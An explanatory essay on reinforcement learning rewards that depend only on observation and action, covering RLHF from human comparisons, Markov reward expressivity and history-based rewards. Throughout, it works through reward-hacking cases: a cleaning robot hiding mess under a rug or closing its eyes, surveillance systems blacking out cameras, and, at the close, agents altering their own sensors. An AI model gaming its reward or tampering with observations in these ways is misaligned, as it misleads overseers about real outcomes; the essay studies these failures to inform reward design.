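# Rewards that depend only on action and observation, and what changes when they are learned from human comparisons

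## What the assumption says, and how rewards are learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Whatever the agent acts on is called the environment. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Most work in the field assumes that someone has already decided what earns a reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts economists, who put much of their effort into estimating an objective from data, with control engineers, who typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute good behaviour for it.

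Work that takes the objective as given usually also assumes that the reward is a function of the agent's current observation and action. This is harmless if the observation contains everything the designers care about, but if something that matters is missing, the function cannot express what they want, and more training does not help. One way to avoid writing the function by hand is to fit it to people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, though the fitted function still has the same inputs unless somebody changes them.

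### A corridor of four squares

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example that includes all the basic terms. A robot is in a corridor of four squares, and the third square is its goal. It has two actions, east and west. Each moves the robot in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, but the robot stays where it is if it hits an end wall. Its sensor gives one reading on the goal square and a second reading on all three of the others.

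The state is the full condition of the world at one moment, whether or not anyone observes it. Here it is the square the robot occupies. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives, here "goal" or "not goal". The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and the policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action (in current systems, usually a neural network). Suppose that standing on the goal square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other square gives 0. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Researchers often discount it by multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the goal after two moves has a return of 0.81.

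The history matters even when the observation never changes. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start on square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and still reads "not goal". Kaelbling and colleagues calculate the new probabilities as 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east and another "not goal", they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has probably run into the east wall and should turn round. A policy that responds only to the current observation can't use this history, so it does the same thing on every square that looks the same.

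### Rewards on states and rewards on observations

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in, so a reward on states is the same as a reward on observations.

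The partially observable version adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation, given the last action and the state it led to. The agent now receives only the observation, o. Kaelbling and colleagues still write the reward as R(s, a), although the agent cannot see s. The reward that the problem defines, R(s, a), is therefore different from an action-observation reward, r(o, a), which can be computed from the agent's current observation and action alone.

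In the corridor, R and r agree. The robot often does not know where it is, but its sensor shows whether it is at the goal, so r can be 1 for "goal" and 0 for "not goal". If the marker is removed from the goal square, all four squares give the same reading. R does not change, but r can now depend only on whether the robot moves east or west, so it cannot distinguish the third square from the first. Partial observability is therefore a problem for the assumption only when the hidden part of the state bears on the goal.

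Textbooks do not always distinguish states from observations. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses s for "a state or observation", which is convenient but leaves unclear which of the two the reward depends on. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explicitly define the reward as a function from observation-action pairs to real numbers, r : O × A → ℝ. They also point out that a "received" reward could be part of the observation, something the agent computes from it, or an extra signal from an outside observer.

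### What "known" can mean

People who say that the reward is known may mean only that the environment delivers a number at each step, in which case the agent needs no formula for it. Rawat distinguishes reinforcement learning, which can work from sampled rewards, from dynamic programming, an older family of planning methods that requires the reward function itself. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* similarly describes the classical setting as one in which the agent perceives its reward on every round, either through a dedicated input channel or through some given way of computing it from the history.

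They may also mean that the designers have a formula. This puts the designers in a stronger position, since they can evaluate the formula on situations that have never come up and argue about whether it is right. The formula may also use quantities that the agent never observes. In a simulator, for instance, the designers have the exact position of every object, even if the agent gets only a camera image.

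Alternatively, a trained network may compute the reward. In that case nobody has specified what it should reward, and this is hard to work out from the network's weights. The designers know the reward only in the sense that they can compute its value for any input, though they did choose in advance what kind of input it takes. Stuart Armstrong's *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (2017) shows this in a formal model of reward learning, where the true reward is unknown and the agent has a finite set of candidates, each a function from observations to real numbers. The agent can have any degree of uncertainty about which candidate is right, but if the designers want something that depends on the state in a way no observation shows, the set doesn't contain the right function.

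### Why chess and Atari scores cause no trouble

A picture of a chess board shows most of the game's state, but not whether a king has already moved and lost the right to castle, how often the position has occurred before, or how many moves have passed without progress. The last two can end the game in a draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes castling rights, the repetition count and the no-progress count as inputs, alongside the last eight positions. The assumption holds here because the observation was designed to include what the rules need to decide between a win, a draw and a loss.

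The Arcade Learning Environment is software that runs Atari 2600 console games as test problems for learning agents. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues make a single game screen the default observation and define the reward separately for each game, typically as the change in score between frames. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a thesis that uses the software, adds that the software finds the score by analysing both the frame and the console's memory. The reward can therefore depend on the console's memory, part of which is hidden from an agent that gets only the screen.

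Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play seven Atari games from raw pixels. They acknowledged that many internal states of the console produce the same screen, and that the score may depend on the whole earlier sequence of actions and observations. They defined the state as that whole sequence but gave the network only the last four frames. This could make the agent play worse, because four frames may not be enough to predict what will score. But it could not corrupt the objective, because the environment still supplied the correct change in score, whether or not the agent could have computed it. (They did deliberately distort the rewards during training, by setting every positive one to 1 and every negative one to −1.) If a network has to compute the reward from the same four frames, the missing information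 can corrupt the objective too.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes games in which an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would call the main goal. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy of doing nothing beat their learning agents, since a player who refuses to play loses no points. The reward in these cases was a valid function of the game's state, but a higher score didn't mean that the agent was playing the way a person would want.

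### Preferences in place of a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) study a setting where the environment supplies no reward. They had in mind tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where people easily recognise success but would struggle to define it in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A human rater watches two trajectory segments and states which is better. A trajectory segment is a short run of consecutive observations and actions, one to two seconds long in their experiments.

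They then say what it would mean for a reward function to lie behind such judgements. Preferences are *generated by* a function r : O × A → ℝ if the rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 whenever

$$r(o^1_0,a^1_0)+\cdots+r(o^1_{k-1},a^1_{k-1}) \;>\; r(o^2_0,a^2_0)+\cdots+r(o^2_{k-1},a^2_{k-1}).$$

This definition gives each moment a value that depends only on that moment's observation and action. The worth of a segment is its partial return, the sum of those values, so the order of events matters only through its effect on the observations. Christiano and colleagues use the definition to score their agents on tasks where a true reward exists. For goals with no true reward, they ask a person to watch the result and judge it against a description in ordinary language. In both cases, they train a network, the reward model, to predict the comparisons and then use it as the reward. This model always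 has the form r̂(o, a), so its inputs are restricted in the same way even when there is no formula to check it against.

In their first footnote, they concede that this is an assumption and add that the Atari experiments depart from it, using a reward that depends on the preceding four observations. They write that in a general partially observable environment, the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could model it. They did not try that version. Later summaries tend to omit the qualification. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as learning the latent human reward r(s, a), replacing the original's observations with states.

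Christiano and colleagues told the raters to judge only events that they could see in the clip. For Atari games, they also told them to disregard how the agent had got into its situation, so a player earned no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. A sum of moment-by-moment rewards needs this kind of judgement, so the raters fit the assumption partly because they were instructed to. But the same instructions had them play each Atari game for five minutes beforehand, so they would have judged the clips using an understanding of the game that they couldn't get from the clips alone.

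### The training loop and the formula

Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. In the second, the software picks pairs of segments from this behaviour and sends them to a rater, who can choose either one, call a tie, or decline to compare them. In the third, supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, except those the rater declined. The policy then trains on the updated model's rewards, its behaviour changes, and the raters see new segments. This scheme is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

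Fitting needs a link between the network's outputs and the rater's choices, and real choices are noisy. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons from 1952. They compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Applied to segments, it gives

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)},$$

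where σ¹ ≻ σ² means that the rater prefers the first segment. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 in one clip and to 2 in the other. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and the predicted probability of preferring the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 would give 0.73 as well, because every term in the fraction then grows by the same factor, exp(100), which cancels. Only the difference between the totals counts.

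Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks the clip with total 3, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater picks the other clip, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Because the loss depends on each clip's summed reward, the correction pushes up the reward for every moment in the preferred clip equally, including moments that had nothing to do with the rater's choice. Over many comparisons, these irrelevant moments also appear in losing clips, which is how training separates them from the good ones.

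In practice, Christiano and colleagues also assume that the rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers a prediction of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95, however much the totals differ. They train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, then rescale and average their outputs. They also send raters the pairs on which those models disagree most, though on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

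### What the experiments found in 2017

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. These tasks already had reward formulas, which the experimenters hid from the agents and used only for scoring. With about 700 comparisons from human raters, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, computed from the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on that reward directly, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads up to success. On a four-legged walking task, agents did better with human comparisons than with artificial ones, because the raters had been told to favour a robot that stood upright, which turned out to help. The evidence is limited, since each result with human raters comes from a single run, and one of the researchers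 did the rating for two of the eight tasks.

Seven Atari games gave a mixed picture, with 5,500 human comparisons for each.

| Game | Outcome against training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Artificial comparisons matched it or came close, with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Artificial comparisons ended near it, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | The same with artificial comparisons; with real raters the agent never beat the first level |
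| Space Invaders, Breakout | Artificial comparisons never matched it, though the agent improved a good deal |
| Enduro | Real raters did better, because they rewarded any progress towards passing other cars |

Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to judge. They also trained behaviours for which no reward formula existed. The best known is a simulated robot's backflip, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

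The tests were meaningful only if the agent learned the goal from the comparisons alone, so the experimenters removed several other sources of information about it. Some tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they removed those endings. They also painted over the score on the Atari screens, because a reward model could have read it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined which parts of the screen drove the predictions of reward models that had the score in view. In Seaquest, the score display was the region that mattered most consistently, and the model needed only to detect that some pixels there had changed. Its predictions became noisy when the score was removed. In Breakout, the model relied on the ball, and removing the score made no difference. A list of the models' inputs would not have shown this difference, since both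 included the score.

Anyone applying this method to a new task has to answer several questions in order, because each answer limits the next. The first is whether any function of the current observation and action can express the goal. If none can, the designer has to choose what else the reward should depend on, such as a few more frames, the whole history, or an estimate of the hidden state. The next question is what the rater can see, which may be less than what the agent observes. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for large torques from their robotics tasks because torques aren't visible in video clips. The designer then has to ask how much the comparisons determine about the reward, since the formula depends only on differences between totals. The last question is what a policy will do when it maximises the learned reward. When Christiano and colleagues fitted reward models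 to early comparisons and never updated them, this led to some strange behaviour.

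## Testing whether a goal can be written as a function of action and observation

A designer can test a goal by looking for two situations that they value differently, but in which the agent receives the same observation o and takes the same action a. If such a pair exists, no action-observation reward equals the true objective, because r(o, a) must be the same in both situations. If no such pair exists, all situations with the same o and a have the same value, which the designer can use as the reward. The corridor robot's goal passes the test when the third square has a marker and fails when it doesn't.

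The search should cover every situation that some policy could bring about, even if nobody has tried that policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and might close its eyes to get it. With its eyes closed, its view is the same whether the office is clean or filthy. A search through the robot's recordings won't find this problem if the robot has never closed its eyes.

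### The best available substitute

At each step, the agent takes an action a, which leads to a state s, and then receives an observation o. If a goal fails the test but the designers still want a reward of the form r(o, a), they might collect data, find out the true value U(s, a) of each step, and choose the r that best fits U by least squares.

For any one pair (o, a), r is a single number, c, while U can take different values depending on s. The expected squared error is the sum over s of P(s | o, a)(U(s, a) − c)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

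$$r^*(o,a)=\sum_s P(s\mid o,a)\,U(s,a),$$

which is the average of U over the states that could lie behind o and a. Bayes' rule gives the weights in this average:

$$P_\pi(s\mid o,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)\,O(o\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}d_\pi(s',a)\,O(o\mid s')}.$$

Here O(o | s) is the probability that the sensor gives o in state s, and d_π(s, a) is the share of steps on which the policy π takes action a and ends up in s. The sensor determines O, but d_π depends on what the agent does. A reward function that looks like a fixed description of the goal therefore assumes the agent will behave so that each observation comes from each hidden state as often as it did in the data.

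While that assumption holds, the mean of the substitute r* equals the mean of U for the policy that produced the data, so a check on fresh data from that policy would show no bias. Errors in the average appear when training changes the policy, as it is meant to.

Some failures of the test do no harm. Suppose the designers care more about a clean room on days when guests are coming, and the robot can neither find out about the guests nor influence them. Among days with the same observation, the share of guest days is then the same for every policy, so a reward that averages over guest and non-guest days still ranks policies correctly. When two situations look alike, it therefore also matters whether the agent can make one of them more common.

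A reward averaged over hidden states can still be independent of the policy. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) converts a true utility that depends on states into its expected value given all the agent's past actions and observations. In a given environment, that expected value is the same for every policy that could have produced the history, because once the whole sequence of actions is known, the policy gives no further information about the states. r* depends on the policy because it leaves out everything before the latest step.

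### A robot with a rug

Suppose the reward per step is 1 in a clean room and 0 in a room with a mess, wherever the mess is. In the data, 95 per cent of the views with no visible mess come from clean rooms, and the other 5 per cent from rooms where the mess is out of sight. The least-squares approximation that depends only on the view is 0.95 when no mess is visible and 0 when one is.

The robot now faces a mess. One attempt at cleaning works 80 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on average, and its true value is 0.80. Pushing the mess under a rug always leaves no mess visible, so it earns 0.95, but its true value is 0.

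Changing the reward values would not make cleaning earn more than both hiding the mess and doing nothing. Let the reward be c for a view with no visible mess and m for a view with a visible mess. Hiding the mess earns c and doing nothing earns m. Cleaning earns 0.8c + 0.2m, which is a weighted average of the two and so can't be higher than both. Refitting the reward on new data doesn't help either. If the data come from a robot that finds a mess in every room and hides it, none of the rooms that look clean are clean. The fitted reward is then 0 for every view, and the robot has no reason to do anything.

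*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a definition that applies here. In its example of a robot with three rooms to clean, a substitute reward is hackable if it ranks some two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even if the true reward for those two rooms is twice that for the attic.

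The designers might next let the reward depend on the action too, and give no reward for the step in which the robot covers a mess. This works over a single step, since covering now earns 0 and cleaning earns 0.76. But suppose the episode lasts ten steps, and the robot acts on the first and waits for the other nine.

| Behaviour | Measured return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then wait | 10 × 0.76 = 7.6 | 10 × 0.80 = 8 |
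| Cover the mess, then wait | 0 + 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 | 0 |

The measured return would match the true one only if the nine steps of waiting gave no reward after covering. But each step combines the action "wait" with a view of a tidy room, exactly as it does after successful cleaning. r(o, a) therefore gives the same reward in both cases, because the action that distinguishes them came earlier and is not an input.

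A penalty for covering would change the ranking. In this example a penalty of 1 is just enough, since it lowers the return from covering to 7.55. Over a hundred steps, covering earns 94.05 and cleaning earns 76, so the penalty would have to be more than 18. Someone also has to anticipate the trick and be able to recognise it from a single action. A real robot's actions are more like small joint movements, and the movements that hide a mess may be the same ones that spread a rug over a clean floor. Rewarding the act of cleaning is no safer because, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out, the robot may then create messes to clean up.

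### Kinds of goal that fail

The simplest failures involve facts the sensor does not register. Everitt and Hutter give several hypothetical cases: a vacuum cleaner that points its sensors at the clean parts of the room, a surveillance system that earns reward for low crime and blacks out its own cameras, and a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. They note that a real-world reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that the agent may be able to corrupt this observation.

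Other goals depend on the past. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019), a robot should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, and should serve food only if the person's hands have been washed and have stayed clean since. Gaon and Brafman warn that a learner that ignores the past may always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty for making it is. This follows from the averaging in the derivation above. If a wanted cup is worth 1, making any cup carries a penalty of 0.2, and 30 per cent of cups follow a request, then the average cup is worth 0.3, which is more than the penalty, so the learner does best by always making one. If only 10 per cent follow a request, the average falls to 0.1 and the learner does best by never making one.

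Some effects occur after the episode ends. A robot might leave a vase near the edge of a shelf, and a week later someone may or may not knock it off. The episode is identical in both cases, so even a complete record of it can't show whether the vase will fall. The reward can at most penalize the risk, which requires the designers to predict how likely the vase is to fall.

Finally, designers may care how the agent reached a result. If a courier robot props open a fire door on its way, its observation at delivery is the same as if it had taken another route. When one identifiable step is at fault, the designers can penalize that step, as with the penalty for covering. They cannot do this when the fault lies in a combination of steps that would each be acceptable alone.

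### A task that no Markov reward can express

The fine for covering shows that a reward can differ from the true objective and still lead to the right behaviour. Formal work on what rewards can express therefore needs a definition of success. Much of this work starts from Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

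In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined which tasks can be expressed by Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Their agents see the whole state, so the results are not caused by incomplete observation. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each format, they proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

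Their central example has two states and two actions. A robot goes back and forth between a left room and a right room and presses one of two buttons in each. The designers want it to use a different button in each room but don't mind which button goes with which room. Let x₁ be the total discounted reward that the robot collects in the left room if it always presses button 1 there, and x₂ the total if it always presses button 2. Let y₁ and y₂ be the same totals for the right room. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Each pair adds up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. For similar reasons, no Markov reward expresses the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

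The designers could instead pick one of the acceptable policies and reward only that one. For any policy that has no memory and no randomness, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this with a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action the policy would take, and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write this reward already knows the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a policy.

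In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that a reward should rank imperfect policies correctly as well as identify the best one, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex problems. Under this stricter standard, they prove that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, it cannot give one objective absolute priority over another, maximise the worst-scoring objective, or maximise one objective subject to a minimum level of another. They also show that it typically can't express an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

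Abel and colleagues tested how often tasks are inexpressible by generating random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare, but it doesn't measure how common they are in practice, because the tasks people care about are not random sets of policies.

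Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. For a set of acceptable policies, it first calculates how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and these neighbouring policies a lower one. Designers need a complete model of a finite environment to use the algorithm, which they seldom have outside toy problems. The model must also be accurate, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

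### Which preferences fit r(o, a)

Bowling and colleagues use observations instead of states, which brings their result closer to the assumption in question. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and ask what conditions those preferences must meet for some r(o, a) to represent them. They also let the discount depend on the current observation and action.

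Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

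If the preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u on whole histories, and the designers can define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises u. Such a reward always exists, but computing it may require remembering the entire past.

For the reward to depend only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must also satisfy an axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. When the same step t is added to the beginning of two histories, the strength of the preference between them must be multiplied by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of histories. If u(h) is the utility of a history h, the utility of h with t in front of it is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for t. Bowling and colleagues prove that suitable r and γ exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

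Designers can also test a goal by checking whether a shared first step ever reverses a preference. The step may weaken or remove a preference, but if it reverses one, no r(o, a) can express the goal. The two-button task fails this test because pressing button 1 in the left room makes button 2 the better choice in the right room, while pressing button 2 first makes button 1 better. The coffee task fails because a request turns an unwanted cup into a wanted one.

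The rug example fails too, though the fine made the reason hard to see. The robot should lift the rug and clean up if it has covered a mess, but leave the rug alone if it has cleaned properly. Setting γ to 0 on the covering step would discourage hiding the mess by cancelling all later reward, but it would also leave the robot with no incentive to go back and clean up.

### Enlarging the state, and what it costs

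Defenders of the standard assumption can reply that the state in these examples is missing information. If the coffee robot keeps a variable for whether an order is unfilled, the reward again depends only on the current situation. Gaon and Brafman write that adding such information is always possible, apart from pathological cases. Adding a marker to the robot's observation for "has covered a mess and not yet cleaned it up" fixes the rug example in the same way.

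A reward machine is a small automaton that changes its internal state when relevant events occur and gives a reward that depends on that state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses the example of a miner who must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, and then go to market. The market looks the same either way, but the machine's state records what the miner is carrying, so the machine can give a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), including the state of an accurate machine in the observation makes the environment Markov again.

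A reward function can sometimes capture attitudes to risk in the same way. A designer may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. If the state includes a running total, the reward for each step can be the increase in the total's square root. The guaranteed return is then worth about 2.24, and the gamble is worth about 1.66 on average. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite recent work that takes this approach to goals such as keeping a running total within a given range.

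Preferences that violate any of the first four axioms do not correspond to the expected value of any utility function, even one that takes the whole history as input, so adding memory does not help. Giving safety absolute priority over speed violates continuity, because no gain in speed would justify even the smallest chance of harm. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one average subject to a limit on another can violate both independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward cannot express goals that treat two values as incomparable.

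Memory also doesn't help when the fact never entered the agent's history. If someone else swept the mess under the rug before the robot arrived, the record of the robot's actions and observations may contain no trace of it. The designers then have to estimate what is under the rug or find another source of information.

Even when enlarging the state to track the past works, it makes learning harder. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), the enlarged state space is the product of the original states and the states of one automaton for each reward condition. Tracking twenty yes-or-no facts about the past can therefore multiply the number of states by about a million. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly notes that when states are hidden, an equivalent reward in terms of actions and observations always exists, but it often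 involves long-term dependencies that make it too hard to use.

Someone also has to work out what the agent should remember. The algorithms in Gaon and Brafman's paper try to learn this from experience. They store sequences that led to a reward and sequences that didn't, fit an automaton that separates them, and add the automaton's state to the agent's state. Gaon and Brafman prove that, with one of the automaton learners they use, the agent converges to an optimal policy in the limit if a finite automaton can describe the reward. But the method needs an environment that already gives the correct reward, so it doesn't help a designer who has yet to specify one.

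*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines, which are finite automata, are unsuitable for tasks that involve counting. A machine with a fixed number of states can't check that a robot has returned as many tools as it borrowed if there is no limit on how many it can borrow. The paper replaces the automaton with a more powerful monitor and gives the monitor's state to the agent.

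The extra information must also be available after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) examines policies whose state includes the rewards collected so far. Such a policy needs those rewards to choose its next action, so after deployment the designers must either keep supplying them or give the agent a learned model that estimates them.

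## Choosing what the reward may depend on: recent frames, the whole history, or an inferred state

A designer who cannot write a goal as r(o, a) can let the reward depend on more than the latest step. The smallest extension is a window of recent observations and actions. In Pong, one frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but a reward computed from two consecutive frames can distinguish an approaching ball from a departing one. A window is enough when the last few steps contain the missing information.

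A reward that depends only on the last k steps can fail in long episodes. Suppose the robot that covers a mess with a rug gets 0.95 per step for a tidy view, but nothing if it covered a mess during the last k steps. In an episode of n steps, covering the mess and then waiting gives a total reward of 0.95(n − k), while cleaning gives 0.76n on average, so covering gets more reward whenever n is greater than 5k. With a window of four steps, the reward ranks the two behaviours correctly in a ten-step episode (5.7 for covering, 7.6 for cleaning) but wrongly in any episode longer than twenty steps. A longer window only raises this limit, so a window works if the designers know how long episodes last.

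Wider windows also make the reward harder to learn. With ten possible views and four actions, one step has 40 combinations and four steps have 2.56 million. A neural network doesn't need an example of each, but every added frame gives it more details that may correlate with the raters' choices by chance.

### The whole history

A reward can also take the entire history as its input. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, such a reward can in principle be given only for as long as the agent has followed that policy. In their example, an agent on a grid should push a diamond into a goal area, and it would be rewarded only for taking one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. They admit that this is useless in practice because, as with the reward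 of +1 for copying a chosen policy, the designers would already know what the agent should do.

A better argument for using the whole history is that the probabilities of the hidden states given that history do not depend on the policy, unlike the weights that determine the best r(o, a).

The proof assumes that the agent chooses each action from the history so far, perhaps with some randomness, and from nothing else. Write h_t for the history a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t. In the model that Everitt and Hutter use, each step contributes three factors: π for the action, T for the new state and O for the observation. Multiplying them over all the steps gives the joint probability of the states and the history:

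$$P_\pi(s_0,\dots,s_t,h_t)=\underbrace{\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})}_{C_\pi(h_t)}\;\times\;\underbrace{P(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t}T(s_{k-1},a_k,s_k)\,O(o_k\mid s_k)}_{W(s_0,\dots,s_t,\,h_t)}.$$

C contains the policy but no states, and W contains the states but no policy.

To get the probability of the states given the history, divide by the sum over all possible sequences of states. C is the same in every term of that sum, so it cancels:

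$$P_\pi(s_0,\dots,s_t\mid h_t)=\frac{C_\pi(h_t)\,W(s_0,\dots,s_t,h_t)}{\sum_{s'_0,\dots,s'_t}C_\pi(h_t)\,W(s'_0,\dots,s'_t,h_t)}=\frac{W(s_0,\dots,s_t,h_t)}{\sum_{s'_0,\dots,s'_t}W(s'_0,\dots,s'_t,h_t)}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on π. Summing over the earlier states then gives the probability of the current state, s_t. Dividing by C is valid for any policy that could have produced the history, since C is then greater than zero. C does not cancel for r(o, a), because the sum then includes the many histories that end with the same o and a, and C differs between them.

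Suppose the robot always starts in front of a mess and makes one attempt either to clean it, which still works 80 per cent of the time, or to cover it. Several steps later, the robot is waiting in a room that looks tidy. If the policy covers the mess in a tenth of episodes, 88 per cent of these tidy-looking rooms are clean. If it covers the mess in half of them, 44 per cent are clean, and if it always covers the mess, none are clean. A reward that depends on the whole history can be 1 if the robot cleaned and 0 if it covered the mess, and these values stay correct however often the policy does either.

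### Where the proof stops helping

The designers need to know the starting probabilities and the functions T and O, because they all appear in W. Suppose that while the robot is waiting, a janitor may lift the rug and clean up, leaving no trace the robot can see. If this happens with probability 0.1 per step, there is a 39 per cent chance that the mess is still there after nine steps. If the probability is 0.01, the chance is 91 per cent. Designers who assumed 0.1 when the true probability was 0.01 would give the robot a reward of 0.61 for a room that has only a 9 per cent chance of being clean.

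Fitting the reward to recorded histories and their true values would avoid the need to write down the dynamics. But the records only include histories that some policy produced. Although the proof guarantees that the correct value for a new history does not depend on the policy, it does not guarantee that a fitted network will predict that value.

The proof also fails if whoever chose the actions had information that is missing from the robot's history. The policy's factor is then π(a_k | h_{k−1}, s_{k−1}), which contains a state and so doesn't cancel. Suppose half of all rooms have a mess under the rug, and a person in the room collects data by steering the robot with a remote control. She can see a bulge in the rug that the robot's camera misses. She has the robot lift the rug if there is a mess and wait otherwise. In her data, every room where the robot waits is clean, so a reward fitted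 to the robot's histories gives 1 for waiting. When the robot later waits without her help, the room is clean only half the time. A script that steers a simulated robot using the exact position of every object can cause the same error. The designers can avoid it by including in the history whatever the operator saw, or by collecting data with a policy that uses only the robot's own observations.

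The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length. With 40 combinations of action and observation per step, there are about 10¹⁶ possible histories of ten steps. In practice, a network has to compress the history, and may discard information that the reward depends on.

### Why an agent would alter its observations

If the reward depends on observations, the agent can increase it by changing how the sensor works, as well as by hiding things from a sensor that works properly.

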